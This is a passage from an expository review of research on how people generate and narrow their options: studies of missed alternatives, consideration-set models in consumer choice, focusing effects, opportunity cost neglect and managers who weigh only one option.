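| Build car parks around the town and run shuttles | 57.5 | 3% |
| Charge less for parking permits for shared cars | 55 | 10% |

The student newspaper had written a lot about the idea of a high-rise car park, which may be why so many students mentioned it. Only about 7 percent of students thought of the best action, so if coverage applied to options that people come up with on their own, the average student's list would have a coverage of about 7 percent.

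The figures make the students' loss look larger than it was. They needed only one good action, and most of them had the second best. Missing 22 or 23 of the 25 good actions would matter much more if the university rejected the high-rise car park as too expensive. The standard is also demanding, because it compares one person with a whole group, and the cutoff of 45 is somewhat arbitrary. However, Gettys got similar results with different ways of grouping and rating the actions, and with a second problem about finding housing for a Canadian friend who had no money and wasn't allowed to work.

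Lack of effort does not seem to be why people think of so few good actions. In a later experiment, one group could earn up to a dollar per action, depending on its quality, another received 50 cents per action regardless of quality, and a third was unpaid. The group paid a flat 50 cents did somewhat better than the unpaid group, but people in all three groups still thought of only two or three good actions.

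They also overestimated how well they had done. When the researchers asked how many good solutions were still missing, people typically said about three, when there were more than twenty. Gettys called such people "fat and happy" and compared the problem to high blood pressure, which a patient can have without noticing. He argued that people judge whether anything is missing by searching the same memory that failed to produce it. In the search models' terms, they stop looking because they underestimate what is left to find.

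The participants could have thought of many of the ideas they missed. Only about 10 percent suggested painting the parking lines closer together to fit more of the smaller cars that people had begun to drive, though all of them must have used the same idea to squeeze another book onto a full shelf. In another experiment, students listed actions until they ran out of ideas, and then the researchers gave them hints. Some students received general hints, such as looking for ways to get more parking without building more spaces. Others received specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together, and had to think of similar solutions.

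| After the hint | General hints | Specific examples |
|---|---|---|
| New broad categories of action, out of 6 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| New distinct actions, out of 40 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The students who received general hints evidently already knew enough to think of more solutions. The specific examples were less useful, and most of the ideas they prompted were small variations on the example. Time away from the problem didn't help much either. Students who came back a week later mainly elaborated on what they had already written.

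### Whether experts do better

The people in these experiments were mostly students, but the first evidence on experts suggested that they miss about as much. Gettys reports that experienced mechanics came up with almost exactly as many explanations for a car's faults as other people did. In another study, participants saw which courses a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The lists made by university curriculum advisers contained the right answer with a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for lists made by students. Listing every reasonably likely subject would have raised the probability to 0.91.

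A group of graduate students did much better. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented and motivated students. They averaged 26 different actions each, and 10 of the 12 thought of the best-rated one, giving students more money. Expertise did not seem to explain this, because the same people also did better than undergraduates on the problem of the Canadian friend, about which they had no special knowledge. They thought of actions in 5.0 of the six broad categories, compared with 3.2 for undergraduates.

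The graduates also scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. The test asks for unusual uses of household objects, such as a coat hanger. Engelmann and Gettys suspect that this ability explains the graduates' results, and they regard the effect of expertise as unsettled. The graduates also had advantages in the first experiment, where the researchers asked them to continue after they said they had finished, then gave them a week to add more. The list of good actions was also compiled from those 12 people's suggestions, so it may have left out options that none of them thought of.

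### Why an expert's first idea may be enough

Missing most of the good options matters less if the first one a person thinks of is good. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues came to this view in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult decisions. In most cases the commanders had considered options one at a time, without comparing them, and taken the first that was good enough. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A commander recognises a fire as a familiar type, which brings a typical response to mind, and then imagines carrying it out. If it seems likely to work, the commander goes ahead. If there is a problem, the commander modifies the plan or thinks of another.

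These interviews relied on commanders' memories and couldn't show whether a better option had been available. This is easier to check in chess, because strong players and computers can rate every legal move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) had players think aloud while choosing moves. The first moves the players considered were much better than a random selection of legal moves.

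In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) found a similar pattern in handball. They showed players scenes from games, asked them what they would do, and then had them think of further options and pick the best. About 60 percent chose the first option they had thought of. Players who thought of only one or two options made more good decisions than those who thought of five or six. Johnson and Raab concluded that experienced players do well to take the first option that comes to mind.

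Some players may have stopped early because their first option was obviously right, while those in difficulty kept looking, so the result doesn't prove that thinking of more options makes decisions worse. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would have to control how many options each player generates.

Two later chess studies suggest that the advantage of the first idea depends on skill. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy, Raab and colleagues gave 34 players positions from games and asked each for a quick choice, then other possible moves, and finally the best one. The players thought of about three moves on average and often stayed with the first. The quality of the moves fell from the first to the second and again to the third. Time pressure made most players' choices worse, but not those of the strongest group.

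Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 players who were mostly weaker, though still experienced. The first move these players thought of was not clearly better than the later ones. Their quick choices were no worse than those they made after thinking, but time pressure was a particular problem in tactical positions, where they had to spot an immediate threat or opportunity. Both studies used the same four positions, and Raab and colleagues concede that one position had six good moves while others had fewer, so the exact skill level at which the first idea becomes reliable remains uncertain.

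The findings from chess and parking can both be right. Chess players have seen thousands of similar positions and learned which moves worked, and every piece is in view on the board. The students had probably never dealt with a parking shortage, and the list of possible actions had no obvious end. The researchers also measured different things. A player's first move can be much better than average even if the best move never comes to mind, and a student who misses more than twenty good actions can still recommend a sensible one.

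Adam Morris and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation that would fit both cases. In nine experiments with almost 4,000 people, they found that people tended to think first of options that had been valuable in the past, even when that value was irrelevant to the current question. People then compared those few options by what mattered at the time. For instance, someone choosing dinner for a guest who can't eat dairy may first think of several dishes that have been popular before, reject the ones with cheese, and choose from the rest. This takes little effort and usually produces something suitable. But a dish the cook has rarely made may not come to mind, even if it is the best one for this guest.

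## Evidence that options outside the set go unevaluated

Researchers can't tell from sales records whether a shopper who left a brand on the shelf overlooked it or examined it and disliked it. The difference matters to the manufacturer, because improving the product might win over a shopper who disliked it but would do nothing for one who never looked at it.

Researchers can ask people which options they considered or track where they look. But people forget, and they can look at an option without evaluating it, so much of the recent work tries to infer what they considered from their choices.

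### What the 78 percent means

In an often-quoted result from Hauser's *Testing the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Significance of Probabilistic Choice Models* (1978), consideration sets accounted for 78 percent of the explainable uncertainty about people's choices, and preferences accounted for 22 percent. Hauser measured a model's usefulness by how much of this uncertainty it removes, so each piece of information added to the model can be credited with the further uncertainty it removes. As Hauser and Wernerfelt describe the analysis, the first step limited the model to the options each person considered, and the second added the person's preferences, taken from pairwise comparisons.

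Suppose a shopper is equally likely to buy any of 16 brands. Finding out which one would take four yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is 4 bits. Learning that he considers only four of the brands reduces it to 2 bits. If his stated preferences then give one of the four a 70 percent chance and the others 10 percent each, 1.36 bits remain. Knowing the set removed 2 bits and knowing his preferences removed 0.64, so the set accounts for 76 percent of the reduction.

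That share depends on the size of the market. If there were 64 brands and the shopper still considered the same four, the set would be credited with 86 percent, even though his preferences would matter just as much to his choice among the four. The share also depends on the order of the steps, because preferences are credited only with what the set leaves unexplained. If he had rated all 16 brands and given high ratings only to the four he considers, his ratings alone could have removed much of the same uncertainty.

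The 78 percent shows that a forecaster who knows someone's consideration set already has most of the information the model can use. It doesn't show that people ignore the other brands, or that preference plays a small part in choice. Later authors often leave out the word "explainable". Hauser and colleagues refer to 80 percent of the uncertainty in choice models, and *Consider or Choose* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) refers to as much as 78 percent of the variation in customers' choices. If half of all the uncertainty were explainable, 78 percent of that half would be 39 percent of the total.

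### Why a single set of choices can't settle it

The market forecasters' two-stage formula, added up over every consideration set *C* that contains option *j*, gives the probability that a person chooses *j*:

P(*j*) = Σ P(*C*) × P(*j* | *C*)

Suppose 50 percent of shoppers consider only brands A and B, and 40 percent of them choose A. Another 20 percent consider A, B and C, and 25 percent of them choose A. The remaining 30 percent don't consider A. A's share is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 25 percent.

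Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard* that this formula fits any data unless it is restricted further. If a quarter of shoppers buy A, they may have considered only A, and buyers of every other brand may likewise have considered only that brand, in which case preferences play no part. But everyone could equally have considered every brand, and a quarter liked A best. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to see how choices respond when the options change and assume something about how consideration works.

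### Taking an option away

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each option with a fixed probability, whatever else is on offer, and then takes the best of those noticed. If *γ*(*a*) is the probability of noticing option *a*, then

P(*a*) = *γ*(*a*) × Π (1 − *γ*(*b*))

where the product runs over every option *b* that the person likes better than *a*. In other words, the person chooses *a* only after noticing it and missing everything better.

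Suppose a woman at a canteen always prefers soup to salad, and either to nothing. She notices the soup on 40 percent of days and the salad on 90 percent. The table shows what she chooses when the canteen offers both and when it runs out of one.

| On offer | Soup | Salad | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and salad | 40% | 54% | 6% |
| Soup only | 40% | – | 60% |
| Salad only | – | 90% | 10% |

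The other rows show that she prefers soup, although most people would infer the opposite from the first row. Removing the soup raises the salad's share from 54 to 90 percent, because she had passed over the salad whenever she noticed the soup. Removing the salad leaves the soup's share at 40 percent, because the salad never kept her from choosing soup. In a standard logit model, which keeps the ratios between the remaining options' shares fixed, removing the salad would have raised the soup's share to 87 percent.

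With three or more options, we can calculate how often a person notices each one, even without knowing her preferences, by comparing how often she takes nothing from each pair.

However, the same table could describe customers who look at everything. Suppose 40 percent of the canteen's customers like soup enough to eat it, 90 percent like salad enough, the two tastes are unrelated, and everyone who likes both takes soup. The shares would be the same. Manzini and Mariotti acknowledge that their model is a special case of random utility, the standard theory in which people choose the best of everything available but their tastes vary. Their method separates attention from preference only if the customers who took nothing would have liked the soup.

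The assumption of fixed attention is also open to doubt. Manzini and Mariotti point out that removing one of two near-identical options may make people less likely to notice the other, which their formula doesn't allow.

### Changing a price

Researchers can rarely remove products from a real market, but prices change often. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, use these changes to detect inattention. In an earlier version of the paper, Abaluck and Adams (2017) explain the idea with two insurance plans, a default that people keep if they do nothing and a rival.

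If everyone compares both plans, only the difference in price matters. Raising the default's price by $10 should therefore move as many people to the rival as raising the rival's price by $10 would move to the default. This symmetry breaks down if some people look at the rival only when the default gets bad enough.

Suppose a default plan and its rival have 1,000 members between them. Only 200 people compare the two, and half of those choose the rival. A $10 change in the price difference shifts 10 of the 200. If the rival becomes $10 dearer, the default gains those 10 people. If the default becomes $10 dearer, the rival gains 10 people in the same way, but the increase also prompts another 40 members to compare the plans, and 22 of them choose the rival. The rival gains 32 people in all, and the excess of 22 shows that more people are paying attention. In general,

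∂ log *μ* / ∂*p*₀ = (1/*s*₁) × (∂*s*₁/∂*p*₀ − ∂*s*₀/∂*p*₁)

Here *μ* is the proportion of people who compare the plans, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the prices of the default and the rival, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are their shares. In the example, dividing 22 by the rival's original 100 members gives an estimated 22 percent rise in attention. The true rise is 20 percent, and the estimate is slightly off because the formula is exact only for tiny price changes.

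The formula gives only changes in attention. To get the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone would compare plans if the default became expensive enough or that attention follows a particular curve.

The test can miss inattention. The woman in the canteen overlooks the soup on 60 percent of days, but her attention doesn't depend on the price, so her responses to price would be symmetrical. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl accept that their method could also mistake other causes of asymmetry for inattention. For example, people may resent a price increase from their own insurer more than they welcome an equal discount elsewhere. When there are several products, though, inattention should produce a particular pattern of asymmetries, which researchers can check for.

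### Checking the method where the answer is known

To test their method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl ran an experiment in which they controlled the consideration sets. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among ten goods from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only some of the goods, at random prices, and a good was more likely to appear when its price was high. The students had to look at each screen for at least ten seconds, and they actually received one of their choices.

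The researchers then analysed the 7,450 choices without using the record of what had been on the screens. A conventional model, in which the students considered all ten goods, estimated the effect of price on their preferences at less than a third of its true size. Expensive goods had appeared frequently, and the model attributed the effect of this to a tolerance of high prices. Two versions of the consideration model estimated price effects of −0.16 and −0.20, much closer to the −0.17 estimated using the actual screens. They also recovered how strongly price affected the chance that a good appeared, though their estimates for individual goods were less precise.

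This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. But the computer selected the goods using the same kind of formula that the researchers then fitted, and nobody knows whether people form their own consideration sets that way. The students chose from presented sets, and couldn't have bought a missing item even if they had remembered it.

Data from the travel website Expedia come closer to ordinary shopping. The site listed hotels in random order for some searches, so a hotel's position was unrelated to its quality. Abaluck and Adams found that position affected whether people paid attention to a hotel but not how much they liked it. They could also predict which hotels would gain the most from moving into the top two positions, using only data from the third to tenth.

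### Insurance plans that almost nobody leaves

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, mainly for elderly people. Their sample had 79,286 members in 2008 and 2009, who could choose from about 12 plans on average. Each year, 93.7 percent kept the plan they already had.

If all members had compared every plan, their staying put so often would imply that they found switching extremely unpleasant. The estimated cost of getting used to a new plan is $1,224 in the conventional model, nearly three times the average annual premium of $415, but $287 in a second model that allows for inattention. In the second model, an estimated 15 percent of members considered any plan besides their own in a given year. Those members considered about seven plans, so the average across all members was 1.97.

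Members' responses to price support this account. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of rival plans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also cite Kate Ho and colleagues, who found that members did not respond to changes in the premium of the cheapest plan.

Nobody recorded which plans the members looked at, so the figures of 15 percent and 1.97 depend on the model. The model treats the reasons for looking at a plan as unrelated to the reasons for liking it, apart from the features in the data. This may be wrong, because a member who has heard good things about an insurer may be more likely both to look at its plan and to prefer it. Still, it is easier to believe that most elderly people don't reread the list of plans every year than that they would turn down $1,000 to avoid learning how a new plan works.

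The two models also predict different results if people are automatically moved into cheaper plans and allowed to move back. If people consider every plan and find change burdensome, they will move back. If they pay little attention, most will stay in the cheaper plans. Nobody had tried the policy when Abaluck and Adams-Prassl wrote, so their data could not test these predictions directly.

### Bad choices, eye movements and short searches

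Choices of dominated options are evidence that needs less modelling. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Nobody who saw and understood both would prefer the dominated one, so differences in taste can't explain why someone chooses it. Aguiar and colleagues report that Levon Barseghyan and colleagues found such choices in records of insurance purchases and attributed them to limited consideration.

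Dominated choices are strong evidence of error, but they show that an option went unevaluated only if people understand the options they consider. Someone may read about both insurance plans and misjudge what a deductible will cost, in which case they evaluated the better plan badly rather than failing to evaluate it. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2020) sets out conditions under which researchers can estimate people's attitude to risk and their consideration sets together, even when what people consider depends partly on what they prefer.

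Eye tracking records which options people look at. In a 2011 study that Aguiar and colleagues cite, Elena Reutskaja and colleagues found evidence that people stopped searching once they found an option that was good enough. If someone never looks at an option, they probably gave it little thought, unless they already knew it well. Looking at an option is weaker evidence that someone considered it, since a person can stare at a label while thinking about something else. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl therefore recommend using eye movements as a clue to what people consider rather than as a measure of it.

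Search records have similar strengths and weaknesses. In the 2021 study of dealership visits, car buyers went to 1.1 dealers on average, and Aguiar and colleagues cite a web-browsing analysis in which online shoppers also considered few sites. A person who visits one shop may already know what the others charge, so these counts probably understate how many sellers people had in mind. They are better evidence that people skip the detailed evaluation a visit allows.

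Short searches can be expensive. According to another study that Aguiar and colleagues cite, low-cost information could have made people in the Texas household electricity market better off by $100 or more a year. A short search can still be reasonable, because searching takes effort.

### Is consideration just strong preference?

The rival view is that people have some opinion of every option they know, and the consideration set is just the options they like most, not the result of a separate stage of consideration. On this view, the Californians who rejected General Motors cars without evaluating them had already evaluated the company and formed a low opinion of it.

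Carson and Louviere's *Statistical properties of consideration sets* (2014) uses a simple version of this idea to criticise how researchers collect data. In its example, a survey asks someone who has just bought a product which alternatives they considered. The person names the ones they came closest to buying and leaves out others they thought about. Sets that count only past purchases, like those behind the lowest figures for beer, have a similar flaw.

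Analysing only the options in such a set distorts the results. Suppose people rate their liking for a cheap brand at 2 points on average and for an expensive one at 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each person names only the brands they rate above 1. The expensive brand then appears only in the sets of people who are unusually fond of it. Its average rating among the people who name it is 1.5, compared with 2.3 for the cheap brand among those who name that one. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, so a researcher who looked only at the named brands would greatly underestimate how much price matters.

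Carson and Louviere find that the problem usually gets worse if consideration and choice are separate processes. To correct it, researchers have to model how options get into the set, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl do. Including every option doesn't solve it, because, as Carson and Louviere note, counting options a person has never heard of creates other serious problems. In the bookstore experiment, assuming that students had considered all ten goods also made price seem less important than it was.

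They show that stated consideration sets are unreliable data, not that consideration is the same as preference. They take no position on whether the standard model of choice is correct, and they think consideration and choice may well have different causes in many cases.

Some of the evidence is hard to fit into the rival view. Randomizing the order of hotels on Expedia changed which ones people chose, though it could not have changed how good the hotels were. In Nedungadi's experiments, bringing a brand to mind changed people's choices without changing their opinion of it. A defender of the rival view could reply that being at the top of a list makes a hotel seem more attractive, but that would require counting everything that draws attention to an option as a reason to like it.

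### How far the dispute is settled

Akchen and Mitrofanov tested how well consideration sets alone can explain purchases. In their model, each customer has a consideration set and picks from it at random. Using real grocery sales, they found that this model predicted purchases about as well as more general two-stage models, which have an elaborate second stage for how customers choose from the set. They conclude that consideration sets alone may explain much of the success of two-stage models.

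A defender of the rival view can accept this result but reject the conclusion, because the model is equivalent to a preference ranking with many ties. It ranks all the products in a customer's set equally, above buying nothing, and ranks buying nothing above any product outside the set. Akchen and Mitrofanov point out that the model is a special case of the standard models of preference. Its success shows that a rough division into acceptable and unacceptable products predicts purchases well, but it doesn't show whether customers evaluated the unacceptable ones.

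The model also implies that any two products take equal numbers of customers from each other. If the woman in the canteen picked at random whenever she noticed both dishes, adding soup to the menu would lower the salad's share by 18 points, from 90 to 72 percent, and adding salad would lower the soup's share by the same amount, from 40 to 22 percent. But she prefers soup, so adding it lowers the salad's share by 36 points, while adding salad leaves the soup's share unchanged. The model can't represent this difference without preferences in the second stage.

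The experiment by Aguiar and colleagues is a more direct test, because they changed the effort of considering the options without changing the options. They recruited 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and collected 12,297 choices. Participants could take 12 tokens for certain or choose one of up to five lotteries, such as an even chance of 50 tokens or nothing. The lotteries paid 20 to 25 tokens on average. In the easy version, the prizes appeared as plain numbers. In the harder versions, participants had to add and subtract three or five two-digit numbers to work out each prize.

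People chose the certain 12 tokens more often as the arithmetic got harder, which should have made no difference if everyone had evaluated every lottery. Aguiar and colleagues then compared random utility with a model called logit attention. In this model, each possible consideration set has a weight, and the chance that someone uses a set is its weight divided by the total weight of all the available sets.

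| Test | Random utility | Logit attention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | not rejected | not rejected |
| Medium version | rejected, but only at the 10 percent level | not rejected |
| Hard version | not rejected | not rejected |
| Same preferences in all three versions | rejected | not rejected |

The last row matters most. Random utility could usually explain the choices at a single level of difficulty, but explaining them across levels required assuming that people's tastes changed with the difficulty of the sums. With logit attention, their tastes could stay the same while their consideration sets changed. Aguiar and colleagues say that they could not have told the theories apart without varying the difficulty. They estimate that limited consideration may have led 24 percent of people to a worse choice in the hard version, compared with 17 percent in the medium version and 4 percent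 in the easy one. The published paper, *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), reports the same conclusion about the two models.

Logit attention can give a separate weight to each of the 32 sets that five lotteries allow. This flexibility makes the test easier to pass, so passing doesn't prove the model right. Manzini and Mariotti's stricter model, which gives each option a fixed chance of being noticed, passed only in the hard version. Participants also did the hard version of each choice first, so practice may explain part of the change.

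Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the claim that people evaluate everything in front of them and differ only in their tastes. The dispute remains open for ordinary sales data, where nobody has varied the effort or the order of the options and both accounts can often fit the same purchases. It is easier to resolve when someone else draws up the list, because a researcher who has the list, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl did with the bookstore goods, knows which options the person never received and doesn't have to infer them from the person's choices.

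## Choosing among options that someone else has named

Unlike the students in the bookstore experiment, people outside the laboratory can usually ask for something that isn't on the list. The man whose friend messages him the names of five deodorants can ask about a sixth. Whether he does may depend on whether he thinks of another one, how much he trusts his friend's selection, and how easy it is to ask.

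In *Focusing in Reasoning and Decision Making* (1993), Paolo Legrenzi, Vittorio Girotto and Philip Johnson-Laird studied the simplest case, in which someone names a single option. Participants considered whether to do one particular thing in a foreign city, such as see a film, and could ask questions before deciding. *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, 2009) reports that almost all the participants' questions were about the event itself, and that they hardly asked what else they could do with the time, such as visit a museum.

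Legrenzi and colleagues called this focusing. They argued that people form a mental model of the decision and consider only the alternatives it contains, which are usually the ones the problem mentions. *Cultural Differences in Opportunity Cost Consideration* (Zhang, Ji and Li, 2017) describes another version of the task, in which participants also received information about other things to do in the city and were more likely to ask about alternatives.

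The questions are only indirect evidence of what people had in mind. A tourist who asks only about the film may already know that the city has museums, and someone who hears "Would you like to see this film?" will tend to ask about the film. Del Missier and Ferrante (2007), in *Focusing effects in predecisional information acquisition*, call the original evidence weak but found stronger support in three experiments. They distinguish representational focusing (roughly, not thinking of the museum at all) from search-related focusing (thinking of it but not looking into it). Changing how people represented the problem reduced focusing, and so did changing the values involved. The second result fits the search models, in which people search further when they expect to gain more from searching.

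Cherubini, Mazzocco and Rumiati (2003), in *Rethinking the focusing effect in decision making*, concluded that people consider the alternatives that seem relevant, whether or not anyone names them. After reproducing the original result, they showed that people could disregard an alternative that the problem mentioned and focus on one that it didn't.

When a problem names two options, people tend to compare them. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* describes an experiment in which Clifford Mynatt and colleagues gave people some evidence about cars and let them select more. Those deciding which of two cars to buy selected information about both. Focusing therefore means that people seldom look beyond the options in front of them, though they may compare those options.

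Seeing an option alone can also make it look better. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Steven Posavac and colleagues in which people rated a brand more favourably by itself than alongside its rivals. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) suggest in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* that this happens in part because people form an early impression of the option and then interpret later information to fit it. As in the search models, overrating that option would make looking for another seem less worthwhile.

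### What else the money could buy

Every purchase has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that it rules out. Economists often assume that shoppers take this cost into account. Frederick and colleagues doubted it, partly because one of them had spent nearly an hour in a shop unable to decide between a $1,000 stereo and a $700 one. The salesman asked whether he would rather have the more expensive stereo, or the cheaper one and $300 worth of CDs. The researcher bought the cheaper one at once, although he had already known the difference in price.

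In their first experiment, 150 students imagined coming across a DVD they wanted for $14.99. Half chose between buying it and not buying it, and the other half chose between buying it and keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. In the first group, 75 percent would buy the DVD, compared with 55 percent in the second. The two descriptions of not buying mean the same thing, so the wording should make no difference to someone who has already thought about other uses for the money. The table gives this result and four others.

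| Choice | Outcome | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $14.99 DVD or nothing | Bought the DVD | 75% | 55% |
| A $399 iPod, a $299 iPod or neither | Cheaper one, among buyers | 37% | 73% |
| A $10 mug or a $3.99 mug, with real money | Cheaper one | 40% | 60% |
| A $1,000 stereo or a $700 stereo | Cheaper one | 59% | 82% |
| Two phones with prices $20 apart | Cheaper one | 30% | 47% |

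In the iPod, mug and stereo experiments, the reminder was a phrase such as "leaving you $100 in cash" beside the cheaper product. In the phone experiment, participants first listed things they would like to buy for about $20, in what looked like a separate study.

In the iPod experiment, reminding participants of the spare $100 shifted buyers toward the cheaper model but didn't change whether people bought an iPod. About half bought neither model, with or without the reminder.

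Frederick and colleagues also tested whether the reminder worked simply by making the price difference more noticeable. Some participants in the stereo experiment saw the phrase "spend $300 more" beside the more expensive model, which drew attention to the $300 without suggesting another use for it. Of these participants, 51 percent chose the cheaper stereo, which was not significantly different from the 59 percent who did so with no reminder.

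In a further experiment, some participants wrote down the advantages and disadvantages of each stereo before choosing. Without a reminder, 13 percent of them mentioned something else they could buy, and even with one, only 30 percent did.

Naming a specific use for spare money can have a different effect from a general reminder of it. The spare $300 was much less persuasive when the researchers suggested spending it on a weekend in Des Moines, Iowa. More people wanted the cheaper stereo when it was bundled with a $300 video recorder than when nobody mentioned the $300. Yet the bundle was a worse deal than the stereo alone, which left buyers $300 to spend on the recorder or anything else. People seem to have judged the $300 by the use the researchers suggested.

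### How large the effect looks now

*Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) combined 39 experiments from 12 papers, including the original. The experiments had 12,093 participants, some of whom took part in more than one. On average, a reminder multiplied the odds of choosing the option it favoured by 1.48. This corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 0.22, a small effect size by convention. The effects in the original experiments were 0.45 to 0.85.

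Those early experiments differed so much from the rest that Maguire and colleagues also calculated the average without them. The odds ratio fell to 1.34 and *d* to 0.16. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, pointed to missing studies only when the early experiments were included.

If 75 percent of people would buy the DVD without a reminder, an odds ratio of 1.48 implies that about 67 percent would buy it with one, and a ratio of 1.34 implies 69 percent. The original experiment found 55 percent, a change of 20 decisions in 100. These ratios suggest that a reminder changes about 6 to 8.

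The effect also varies between studies. Three later papers, each with more than 2,000 participants, found average shifts of 4, 5 and 14 percentage points. The 14-point shift came from a study of whether poor people also neglect opportunity costs. Frederick and colleagues had expected people on very tight budgets to be keenly aware of what else they could buy, but the study found neglect among the poor as well.

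A tight budget can still make people think ahead. In an experiment by Stephen Spiller that Zhang and colleagues describe, participants made 20 simulated purchases over four weeks. Some received $20 of store credit every Monday and others $80 at the start. Those with weekly credit considered more of the upcoming offers before they bought anything. Liad Weiss and Ran Kivetz have argued that people under external constraints can even overestimate opportunity costs.

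Almost all the evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Maguire and colleagues count only one exception, the mug experiment, which had 88 participants and a result of borderline statistical significance. More than half of the experiments concerned consumer goods. In public policy, where the decision maker spends other people's money, one study found no effect, another a moderate effect and a third quite a large one. The study that found a moderate effect asked health-care experts and members of the public whether to fund a new health programme, with or without a reminder that the money could go to other programmes.

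A change in people's choices doesn't prove that they chose better. Frederick and colleagues acknowledge that buyers rarely regret paying for the more expensive product, but add that this may be because people also forget later what else they could have bought.

### Managers who look at one option

Paul Nutt studied decisions in organisations for two decades. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) covers 356 decisions by managers in the United States and Canada about matters such as new products, equipment, staffing and prices. The managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20 percent of cases. When they did, 70 percent of the decisions succeeded, compared with 56 percent otherwise.

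In one case, a company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing one of the pump's main parts, a heat wheel. The manufacturer spent eight years trying to develop the wheel but never found a suitable material. The chief executive didn't try to redesign the pump without the wheel or look for another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. The project ended only when energy became cheaper.

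Nutt also compared the ways managers found their options.

| How managers found their options | Decisions | Still in use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a ready-made solution | 223 | 55% |
| Copied one organisation | 25 | 59% |
| Combined the practices of several organisations | 21 | 71% |
| Searched the market once | 34 | 63% |
| Searched repeatedly, learning each time | 9 | 100% |
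| Designed something new | 44 | 63% |

Managers did best when they looked at several organisations or searched repeatedly, but they made only 30 decisions in these ways. All nine repeated searches succeeded, though nine successes in a row would happen about one time in 13 even if the true success rate were 75 percent.

Nutt didn't assign managers to look at one option or several, so something else may explain the difference. Managers with more time or more support from colleagues may find it easier to examine alternatives and to carry out their choice. The 133 managers who didn't start with a ready-made solution also all began by setting an objective or showing why a change was necessary. Their decisions may have lasted longer because of that, rather than because they looked at more options.

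Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation adopted it and kept using it, so a completed merger counted as a success even if it lost money. He reports that decisions in wider use also tended to score higher on his measures of value. But the study can't show how often a rejected or undiscovered option would have been better, which we would need to know to measure coverage.

To check managers' memories, Nutt questioned the decision maker and one other person separately, compared their accounts with documents, and kept only the cases on which they agreed. He checked again two years after each decision took effect. However, an executive at each organisation suggested which decision to study, so the 356 decisions may not be typical. The figures are reasonable evidence that managers often consider only one option, but weaker evidence that considering a second would have raised their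 success rate by 14 percentage points.

### What happens to the reasons behind a shortlist

When people have several options, how someone drew up the shortlist can affect the final choice. Suppose a woman rejects every flat that costs more than $1,500 a month. Two remain, at $1,050 and $1,450, and the more expensive one has a slightly nicer kitchen. Having already counted both as affordable, she may choose the one with the nicer kitchen and forget that it costs $400 more a month.

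Chakravarti, Janiszewski and Ülkümen (2006), in *The Neglect of Prescreening Information*, found in four experiments that people who screened the options first made systematically different choices from people who didn't. They chose differently because they gave less weight to the information they had used for screening and more to what they learned afterwards. The last two experiments traced this to categorisation. Once people had grouped the surviving options together, how easily each had passed made little difference to which one they chose.

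Lee Roy Beach and two colleagues had reported a similar result in 1992. People in their research gave little weight to the information used for screening when they judged the options that remained. Beach's image theory, one of the models in Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), also divides choice into two stages, with people first rejecting options that conflict too much with their standards.

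It is reasonable to give rent somewhat less weight if every remaining flat costs between $1,400 and $1,500, because the rents differ so little. The mistake is to ignore a large difference that remains, as in the example.

The people in these experiments did their own screening and could have remembered what they learned. Someone who receives a finished shortlist may never have seen the rents. A recipient who knows only that every flat is within budget can't give the $400 its proper weight without asking for the figures. The experiments therefore don't measure whether people neglect information from someone else's screening, though they give some reason to expect it.

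### Why people stay within a list

A person may stay within a list because it holds their attention, because they infer that whoever made it chose well, or because looking elsewhere takes effort. Information about other things to do could have influenced Legrenzi's participants in any of these ways, since it drew attention to the alternatives, implied that they were worth considering, and saved people the trouble of thinking of them.

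It can be sensible to infer that a list contains the best option. If the friend in the shop had picked five of the 32 deodorants at random, the list would have a 16 percent chance of containing the best one. Suppose a careful selection would contain it 90 percent of the time. If the man is 90 percent sure that his friend chose carefully rather than at random, he should put the chance that the list contains the best one at 83 percent. If he is only 50 percent sure, he should put it at 53 percent, which gives him much more reason to ask about the others.

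People also make such inferences in experiments. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that participants treat whatever a researcher tells them as relevant, as they would in conversation. A participant who reads about $100 in spare cash might therefore take it as a hint to be thrifty. Frederick and colleagues checked this by asking how important it was to be frugal and how guilty or frivolous the more expensive product would make people feel. The reminder changed none of the answers. The result of the phone experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants had thought of the other purchases themselves and had no obvious reason to connect the two tasks.

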